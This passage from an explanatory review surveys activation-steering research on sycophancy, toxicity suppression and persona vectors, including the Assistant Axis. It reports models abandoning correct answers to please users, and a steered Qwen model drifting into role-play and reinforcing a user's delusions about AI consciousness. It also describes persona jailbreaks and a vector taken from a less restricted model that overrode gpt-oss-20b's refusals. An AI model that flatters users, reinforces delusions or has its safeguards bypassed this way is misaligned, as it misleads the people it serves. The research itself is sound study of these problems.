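The improvement transferred unevenly to other questions. On MMLU, the share of abandoned answers fell from 52.0% to 44.4% for Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% for Llama, though a truthfulness prompt did slightly better for Llama. On ARC, a set of science questions, the share fell from 53.4% to 46.7% for Llama but hardly changed for Gemma.

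Genadi and colleagues also tried steering Gemma along ITI's truthful direction. This improved accuracy before and after the user's challenge, but Gemma abandoned its answers just as often. The two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. In Gemma, giving true answers and defending them seem to be largely separate, although the 2023 forum experiment had suggested that sycophancy and untruthfulness share a cause. The selected heads put most of their attention on the user's disagreement and the model's apology, so steering them may reduce how much these words influence the second answer.

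### Attribution-guided steering

Another approach is to find the words in the prompt that lead to a sycophantic answer. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU in prompts where one or two fictional experts endorsed a wrong answer. They measured sycophancy as the share of prompts on which the model chose the endorsed answer.

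They found the influential words with integrated gradients, which estimates each token's contribution to the chosen answer by tracking how the answer's score changes as the input moves from a blank baseline to the real prompt. For sycophantic answers, they replaced the five most influential tokens with padding and recorded how the activation at the last token changed. The steering vector v is the original activation minus the altered one, averaged over up to 50 prompts. During generation, they add αv to the activation h at a late layer and rescale the result to the original length of h.

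Sycophancy fell in all 30 configurations, which combined five 8-billion-parameter models with six prompt layouts. The best result for each model was:

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.0-8B | 33.7 | 24.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the similar final rates as a sign that steering moves the models into a state where they defer much less. But the models may instead have stopped basing their answers on the questions. Each question appears three times, with the experts endorsing a different wrong option each time. A model that always answered "A" would match the experts on one of the three prompts for each question where A is wrong, or about 25% of prompts overall. A model that ignored the experts and answered 60% of the questions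 correctly would match them about 13% of the time.

Three configurations across two models ended at exactly 24.3%, which would happen if both models always gave the same letter. The sign of the vector is also puzzling, because the published formula adds the contribution of the tokens that drove the sycophantic answers, which one would expect to increase sycophancy. This could be a notation error, or the vector could work by disrupting the model.

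Accuracy after steering would settle the question, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report it. They chose the steering layer and strength solely to lower sycophancy, using a subset of the test questions. Their experts are also always wrong, so the experiment can't measure any loss of justified agreement. The drop from 76.5% to 24.3% shows that the model followed the experts less often, but not that it answered better.

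### A failed search and its safeguards

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) searched for a steering direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B and didn't find one. When a model answered a trivia question correctly, they challenged it in one of four ways, such as by expressing doubt or claiming expertise. Qwen switched to a wrong answer 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%.

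They recorded the residual stream just before the second answer and compared cases where the model switched with cases where it held firm. Some questions provoke more switching than others, so they made the comparison within each question. Otherwise, the direction might have represented the topic. Four safeguards then tested the direction:

- They left out every example from one question, built the direction from the others, and tested it on the omitted question.
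- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure. This measured how well a meaningless direction would appear to work by chance.
- They ran the same procedure on a property they knew to be present, whether the prompt contained a challenge at all.
- Before the test, they set a minimum AUC of 0.70 for a usable direction, which also had to beat the shuffled labels by a clear margin.

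In a pilot with 52 examples, the direction appeared to work, with an AUC of 0.81 on the examples used to build it, but the AUC fell to 0.53 on held-out questions. Each activation had about 30 times as many numbers as there were examples, so a difference of means could separate almost any arbitrary grouping of them. With the full data, the best held-out AUC was 0.58 for Qwen, against a chance threshold of 0.57 from shuffled labels, and 0.55 for Llama, against a threshold of 0.58. The same procedure detected perfectly whether a challenge was present, although that is much easier to detect.

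Aamir and Bin Adil planned to steer only if a direction passed their prediction test, so they never tested whether steering would work. A direction that predicts poorly could still have a causal effect. Their result is best understood as a warning against testing a direction on the examples used to build it, and as evidence against a strong linear signal at one position in two very small models.

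### Polite agreement after steering

Steering can also leave subtler sycophancy behind. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a well-reasoned reply and an agreeable one. Some of the agreeable replies show hedged sycophancy, which avoids open disagreement through cautious wording. For example, a user says they are burning out and asks whether their manager is right that working late every night is the only way to prove commitment. The hedged reply finds "some truth" in the manager's view and suggests a middle ground.

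Difference-of-means steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 45 new prompts from 66.67% to 75.76%, but the share of errors classified as hedged sycophancy rose from 26.67% (about 4 of 15) to 63.64% (about 7 of 11). Open emotional agreement fell from about 7 errors to 2. These counts are very small, and in Beacon, the tested model classifies its own errors. Even so, a measure that detects only open agreement could overstate the benefit of steering.

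### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Agreeing with whichever of tea or coffee a user prefers, abandoning a correct answer and accepting an expert's claim are different behaviours, and Llama-3.1-8B represents factual and opinion sycophancy in different directions. *BASIL* (2025) adds that a user's view can be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. A model that follows a supposed Nobel laureate on a difficult question isn't necessarily being sycophantic. In the trivia experiment, however, the same challenges led the two models to correct only about 13% of their initially wrong answers and to abandon a far larger share of their correct ones.

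It also matters when researchers record activations. Baez and colleagues recorded them at the end of the conversation, after the model had agreed or disagreed, so the activations could reflect what it had already said. Aamir and Bin Adil had to predict the outcome before the reply began. Buchan also measured before the reply and obtained an AUC of 0.81 on new topics, but part of that signal could have come from the topic, since some topics attract much more agreement than others. Comparing outcomes within each question removes the effect of topic. Model size may also matter, since Aamir and Bin Adil's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

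Finally, Vennemeyer and colleagues built their vectors with genuine agreement among the negative examples, while Buchan built his by comparing all agreement with all disagreement. This may explain their different results better than the choice of layer, because Buchan found the same loss of justified agreement halfway through the model, at layer 16.

Buchan proposes an experiment to find out why the steering vector can't target sycophantic agreement alone. Individual attention heads may separate sycophantic agreement from agreement with correct statements before their outputs are added together in the residual stream. If so, steering those heads should reduce only the sycophantic kind. If the difference instead emerges as the model writes its reply, steering heads at a single layer should fail just as steering the residual stream does.

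## How is toxic language suppressed, and what does it cost?

A vector against sycophancy can also suppress justified agreement. Similarly, steering against toxic language can suppress harmless text, which often shares words with abuse. Automatic classifiers can wrongly flag swearing between friends, reclaimed slurs, and replies that quote an insult to condemn it. Researchers rely on such classifiers to judge whether steering has worked, and the labelled comments they use to build their vectors can contain the same errors.

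### How researchers measure toxicity

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, cut each in half, and used the first halves as prompts for models to complete. About 22,000 of these prompts are toxic. Some of the others, such as those ending in "full of", still lead models to swear. When GPT-2 completed each prompt 25 times, at least one completion was toxic for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. A paper that scores only one completion per prompt will report a much lower rate.

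The scores came from Perspective API, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues agreed with it on 88% of a sample of human-written texts and 80% of a sample from GPT-2. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes at the end of 2026. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old model outputs with a newer version of the API and found that the models' toxicity rankings had changed. Most of the steering studies below use open classifiers instead.

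To check fluency, researchers usually measure the steered model's own perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises if steering damages its predictions.

### What the classifiers get wrong

Gehman and colleagues note that classifiers overestimate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) explains that identity words appear disproportionately often in abusive training examples, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Scores also vary with dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that toxic-bert, an open classifier, gave African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, against 0.15 for standard American English.

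Average scores can reflect both bias and differences in content, so *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. When sentences were not matched this way, a GLM language model used as a hate-speech classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. With matched sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the wrongly flagged statements about Black people contained reclaimed slurs. Even with matched sentences, the classifiers still missed more real hate speech against some groups than others.

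These errors can affect what a detoxified model writes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested earlier methods, including some that guide generation with a toxicity classifier, and found that they raised perplexity more on African American English and on text that mentions minority identities than on other text. Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia would largely miss this effect. A biased classifier might even give a model a lower toxicity score for avoiding a dialect or an identity word.

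### Subtracting a toxicity vector

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe on GPT-2 Medium to recognise toxic comments in Jigsaw, a large set of labelled online comments. They then subtracted the probe's weights, w, from the residual stream at the last layer:

h′ = h − αw.

Subtracting the probe's vector at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, but raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.6. Subtracting a vector taken from a single neuron instead changed the most likely continuation of "You are such a piece of" from a swearword to "work". No layers follow the last one, so subtraction there works much like a fixed penalty on certain words, which for the probe's vector are mainly swearwords.

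In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on newer models. They compared subtraction with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred texts over rejected ones. The last two columns give perplexity as a multiple of the original.

| Model | Original toxicity | After subtraction | After DPO | Perplexity, subtraction | Perplexity, DPO |
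|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 2.2× | 2.1× |

Subtraction was cheap on GPT-2 but costly on the newer models, and DPO reduced toxicity further on all four.

### Damping the neurons that detect toxicity

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one number as its output. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, measured how well each neuron outside the attention heads could tell 500 toxic Jigsaw comments from 2,000 non-toxic ones. They used the neuron's highest output on each comment and calculated its AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). Their method, AURA, multiplies the output z of every neuron whose AUC is above 0.5:

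z′ = [1 − 2(AUC − 0.5)]z.

A neuron with an AUC of 0.75 keeps half its output, and one with an AUC of 0.9 keeps a fifth. The method has no strength setting to tune, and its multipliers can be built permanently into the weights.

Damping preserves some of the signal these neurons carry for other purposes. When Suau and colleagues instead set all of these neurons to zero in MPT-7B, perplexity rose above 1,000. Damping random neurons also raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity. In the table, toxicity is the RealToxicityPrompts score based on 25 completions per prompt, and accuracy is the average across five question-answering and common-sense tests.

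| Model | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 29.1 → 28.1 | 38.9 → 38.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 9.0 → 9.5 | 50.4 → 48.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 6.0 → 8.0 | 53.1 → 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 6.2 → 7.0 | 57.2 → 57.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 57.1 → 56.9 |

Human raters also found the damped models' text about half as toxic, so the improvement isn't limited to the classifier's scores. AURA works less well when the prompt is toxic. It cut Falcon-7B's toxicity score by 70% on non-toxic prompts but by only 29% on toxic ones.

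AURA isn't always the best choice of multiplier. On Mistral-7B, setting a carefully chosen number of neurons to zero reduced toxicity to 0.103 with slightly lower perplexity than AURA. The same approach lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by about 4 points.

### Moving activations from toxic to non-toxic

Adding a difference of means moves the average toxic activation to the average non-toxic one but leaves the spread unchanged. If toxic text produces more varied activations, some will land outside the normal range. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving its points as little as possible overall.

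Their method, Linear-AcT, treats each neuron separately. It sorts the neuron's values on toxic sentences (a) and on non-toxic sentences (b), pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line to the pairs:

T(a) = ωa + β, where ω = Σ(a − m_a)(b − m_b) / Σ(a − m_a)² and β = m_b − ωm_a.

Here m_a and m_b are the two averages. (The published formula has the spread of b in the denominator, apparently a misprint, since that line would not minimise the squared error.) Suppose the toxic values are 0, 2 and 4 and the non-toxic values are 5, 6 and 7. A difference of means adds 4 to each toxic value, giving 4, 6 and 8. Linear-AcT finds ω = 0.5 and β = 5, which gives exactly 5, 6 and 7. The new activation is

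a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a),

so λ = 0 changes nothing and λ = 1 completes the move. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the first layer, run the model again with that edit in place, fit the next layer, and so on.

They tested the method on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with one completion each. For every method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping the increase in Wikipedia perplexity below 1. "Mean shift" is the same procedure with ω fixed at 1.

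| Method | Gemma-2-2B toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Llama-3-8B toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Activation addition | 3.96 | 14.69 | 53.0 | 5.57 | 9.71 | 65.5 |
| AURA | 2.12 | 14.18 | 53.0 | 1.90 | 9.52 | 65.5 |
| Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) | 0.74 | 14.90 | 52.6 | 1.60 | 9.48 | 64.7 |
| Mean shift | 0.54 | 14.21 | 51.6 | 1.38 | 9.56 | 64.7 |
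| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 14.79 | 51.3 | 1.35 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma and 4.3 on Llama, and lowered MMLU scores by 1 to 2 points. Shifting only the mean worked equally well, so also matching the spread had no measurable benefit for toxicity. The size of the reduction depends on the judge. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the same Gemma outputs, the toxic share fell from 13.4% to 4.1%, a factor of about 3.

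*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) later reduced toxicity by up to 8.2 times on Gemma-2-2B and 8.1 times on Llama-3-8B, using a feedback rule from control engineering to calculate the activation shifts.

### Adapting the strength to each token

All these methods also edit activations that have nothing to do with toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that decides how strongly to steer each token. At each layer, a small classifier estimates the probability that the activation t comes from toxic text:

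g(t) = σ(θ·t + b).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If T(t) is the activation after ordinary steering, the method (DSAS) uses

t′ = [1 − g(t)]t + g(t)T(t).

A token with a gate value of 0.05 receives 5% of the shift, and one with 0.9 receives 90%. Training uses 32 toxic sentences and 64 non-toxic ones. Half of the non-toxic sentences define the target for steering, and the other half train the gate on text that should not be steered.

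In a harmless demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from mentioning bananas. Without steering, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a story about an old man in a forest. With contrastive activation addition (CAA) at a fixed strength, it wrote about computer programming instead, although the original story had nothing to do with bananas. With the gate, it wrote about the old man again.

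They then compared fixed-strength steering with gated steering (DSAS) on a separate set of prompts designed to elicit toxicity. Each cell gives the toxicity score (%) with fixed strength first, then with DSAS.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
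| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

Gating improved all nine combinations. Every setting kept perplexity within 5% of the original and lost no more than 3% of MMLU accuracy. For example, CAA on Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity from 10.7 to 11.1 at fixed strength and to 11.0 with the gate, and MMLU fell from 74.2% to about 73.0% in both cases. A gate can only weaken a given push, so the gain comes from the higher overall strength it allows where the text is toxic.

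DSAS didn't beat every rival in every combination. CAST, an older conditional method that switches steering on or off, scored 11.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, worse than CAA with DSAS but better than the other two gated methods. *GAPS* (2026) independently tested DSAS on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B and found lower perplexity than with ungated steering at the same level of toxicity.

### Does suppression remove the capacity for toxic text?

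AURA makes toxic text less likely but not impossible, even when it is built into the weights. It raised perplexity on toxic comments by a median of 193, compared with 2 or less on Wikipedia.

Training with DPO may not remove a model's capacity for toxic language either. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose vectors promote swearwords and insults. DPO barely changed these vectors, but the neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers moved the stream away from the region that triggers them. Making just seven of these neurons easier to trigger raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency.

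Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that this explanation is incomplete. Changes in the most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect across their four models. Most of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network, slightly more of which reduced toxicity than increased it. The researchers imitated this pattern with small edits to many neurons. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edits matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241 and raised perplexity by only 2%. However, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, a loss barely reflected in perplexity.

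Removing a model's capacity for toxic language probably requires training that targets its internal representations. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained models until a small classifier could no longer tell their activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. Toxicity partly returned after brief retraining on toxic examples, but it stayed lower than with the other methods they tested on GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B.

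Larger models may retain a similar capacity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in the activations of GPT-4o's base model, where it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The chat version also had this feature, and amplifying it produced misaligned answers. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied hazardous concepts rather than toxic language in three sizes of Qwen1.5. Models that behaved equally safely differed in how much hazardous content could be read from their activations, depending on their earlier training.

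### Models that are already polite

Much of this evidence comes from base models. In experiments by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, preference training alone cut toxicity by about half or more, so a typical assistant has less toxicity left for steering to remove.

Steering may still help when someone tries to make an assistant abusive. Suau and colleagues tested Falcon-7B-Instruct with instructions placed before each prompt. Instructions to be polite reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, or 2.35 with AURA added. Hostile instructions raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58, and AURA then halved it. Perplexity rose from 12.2 to 13.1. AURA failed against some instructions to be unethical or foolish, perhaps because the Jigsaw comments used to find the neurons don't cover those traits.

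Newer work includes instruction-tuned models, but average scores measure their rare failures poorly. *CircuitSteer* (2026) evaluates Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50 prompts that target the unwanted behaviour and 50 harmless ones, and measures the average fall in toxicity probability. If a model seldom produces toxic text, the average fall will be small even if steering prevents its worst outputs. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) warned that once automatic scores are very low, reducing them further may worsen the side effects without making the text less toxic to human readers.

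## How do persona vectors steer a model toward a character?

Researchers can build a toxicity vector from large sets of labelled comments, but most character traits have no such data. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in July 2025, need only a plain-language description of the trait. A related method produces vectors for roles, such as a consultant or a ghost.

### From a description to a vector

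Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, and Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, both follow the original method closely. It has four steps:

1. A strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes questions whose answers could reveal the trait, and a scoring rubric.
2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Feng and colleagues use 20 questions for this and keep another 20 for testing.
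3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Researchers discard answers that don't match their instruction.
4. Researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and take the difference of means at each layer. They then steer at the layer where the vector works best.

The third step matters because models don't always follow instructions. If a model refuses to act cruelly, counting its refusals as examples of cruelty would turn the vector partly toward refusal. For their altruism vector, Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other below 50.

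Filtering can't help when a model produces no positive examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that gpt-oss-20b refused to write them whenever its instructions contained the word "evil". They extracted the vector from a less restricted version of the same model and added it to the original. The average evil score then reached 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44, so some answers were extremely evil while others hardly showed the trait. When the model still refused, its written reasoning began to move toward harmful content, then returned to its safety policy.

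The positive and negative answers also follow different instructions, which can still affect the model's activations as it writes. A persona vector may therefore partly represent following an instruction to play a role.

### Which behaviours respond to steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in five categories. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for the target behaviour. For comparison, they described the behaviour to the unsteered model in a prompt.

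| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception, power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth category, style cues, varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

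Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone. Llama already has much of that knowledge, since it scored 89.1 when a prompt named the public figure, so the problem seems to be retrieving it. Adding the same vector at every token may make a model sound like a scientist without leading it to mention radium when it's relevant to the question.

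The ranking of the other categories is less certain. Bas and Novak report that in a separate test of different steering strengths, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both analyses.

As steering strength increased from 1 to 20, the trait score typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance only declined. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompted answers. An answer with a high trait score can therefore still be incoherent or irrelevant. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but some of this difference may come from gibberish that the judge mistook for hallucination.

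Bas and Novak also tested whether vectors work better when the positive and negative examples are further apart. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. It isn't clear whether they measured separation in the activations, because the paper describes it as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. Hundia and colleagues use a separation measure, d′, to choose a layer. The result doesn't contradict that use, because they compared layers for a single trait, whereas Bas and Novak compared traits at a single layer.

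The number of examples may matter more. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering before the text deteriorated.

A model's default character also limits what steering can add. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They found 28 steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, and 18 in gpt-oss-20b out of the 52 they could test normally. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

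A trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so part of this pattern is a ceiling effect. Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, which leaves open whether steering can weaken a natural trait. Feng and colleagues also subtracted them, using vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their trait scores at different steering strengths were:

| Trait | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
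| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering could make the model much less calm and dependable, but not more so. Self-interest hardly rose even at a steering strength of 2, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

### Roles and the default assistant

Unlike a trait such as calmness, a role such as judge or ghost has no opposite to compare it with. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead compared roles with the helpful assistant, the character that a model adopts by default. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

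Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 help compile 275 roles and write five instructions for each. Under each instruction, the target model answered the same 240 questions, including one about people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play. The researchers discarded the answers without role-play and averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, as long as a group had at least ten answers.

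The default assistant answered the same questions, so subtracting its average removes most of what the answers share, such as their format and subject matter:

role vector = (average activation in the role) − (average activation as the default assistant).

Researchers have since used such role vectors against sycophancy. Lu and colleagues mainly studied how the assistant differs from all roles together. They subtracted the average of the full role-play vectors from the default assistant's average and called the result the Assistant Axis.

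Lu and colleagues also found a direction similar to the Assistant Axis by applying principal component analysis to the roles. The main direction of variation ran from characters like bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the evaluator end. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built an assistant vector with the persona-vector method and found a similarity of 0.83 with the published axis.

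Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to fully adopt a role. When instructed to act as a debugger and then asked its name, unsteered Qwen 3 32B identified itself as Qwen, a language model. With steering, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Extreme steering made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, poetic prose. Steering toward the assistant persona reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a dangerous persona.

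Some of the assistant's character seems to predate its training as an assistant. Lu and colleagues added the axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete sentences beginning "My job is to". The completions more often described helpers, such as therapists and consultants, and less often described a religious purpose.

### Drift from the default character

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track how a model's character changes during a conversation. Other language models played the user for up to 15 turns. All three target models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature.

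This drift is only partly gradual, since the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis. Practical questions could bring a model back. For example, Qwen 3 32B took on the persona of an illegal information broker, then returned to the assistant's usual range after several requests for ordinary explanations.

Distance from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers to a later question, at 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance doesn't measure harm directly. In one simulated conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen 3 32B drifted away from the assistant and told a user whose family was worried, "You're touching the edges of something real".

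To limit drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, a form of conditional steering. It acts only when an activation's position along the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold τ. If v is the axis, rescaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v.

In the earlier example with two numbers per token, h = (2, 1) had position 2 along v = (0.6, 0.8). With a threshold of 3, capping adds v once and gives (2.6, 1.8), which has position 3. With a threshold of 1, capping leaves h unchanged.

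Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the default assistant's average position. They applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by almost 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works. When they replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with the cap in place, Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusions.

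Coding may be less safe from drift than it appears in these short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) used a scoring rubric to study 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some models drifted substantially. Some drifted almost immediately, and condensing the earlier conversation didn't reliably restore the default character.

A threshold set for English may also be wrong for other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, assistant vectors from high-resource languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the English vector, compared with 0.71 for low-resource languages.

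### Combining personality traits

If traits were independent directions, an operator could build a character by adding their vectors. Most tests of this idea use the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions).

Feng and colleagues extracted a vector for each end of the five dimensions, then scored the steered model's answers to scenarios based on a personality questionnaire. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors produced high scores for extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. However, the vectors weren't fully independent. For example, the nervous and careless vectors pointed in partly the same direction, perhaps because descriptions of the two traits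 often occur together in training text.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, measured what happens to the traits that an operator isn't trying to change. They steered each trait up and down and recorded the difference between the two results on a scale from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference was 4. They then repeated the experiment with vectors at right angles to one another. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

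| Steered trait | Effect on target | Largest other effect | Effect on target, right angles | Largest other effect, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
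| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other) only lowered the largest unintended effect from 3.1 to 2.9 on average. Results on Ministral-8B-Instruct were similar, except that neuroticism barely responded to its own vector. Fluency was also lower than in the researchers' earlier tests without these constraints. For openness, it was about 4.4 instead of 5.0 when they raised the trait, and about 2.8 instead of 3.8 when they lowered it.

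Putting two trait vectors at right angles may not be enough to steer one trait without affecting the other. Suppose the true directions for two traits are u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Symmetric orthogonalisation, the method in the table, rotates both equally until they are at right angles, giving about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The new vector for the first trait is at right angles to the other new vector, but not to w, the direction the model uses for the second trait. Its component along w is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 0.32, so steering with it would still raise the second trait, though only about half as much as steering with u.

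This geometry explains only part of the result, since the unintended effects shrank by much less than half. Later layers may also link the traits when they process the shifted activations. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have rated warm and lively answers favourably on every trait. The published averages are consistent with 8 to 10 questions per steered trait, the same number that a common version of the questionnaire has for each trait. If the judge was given only those answers, it had to rate neuroticism from answers to questions about openness, for example, so some of the apparent interference may come from the scoring.

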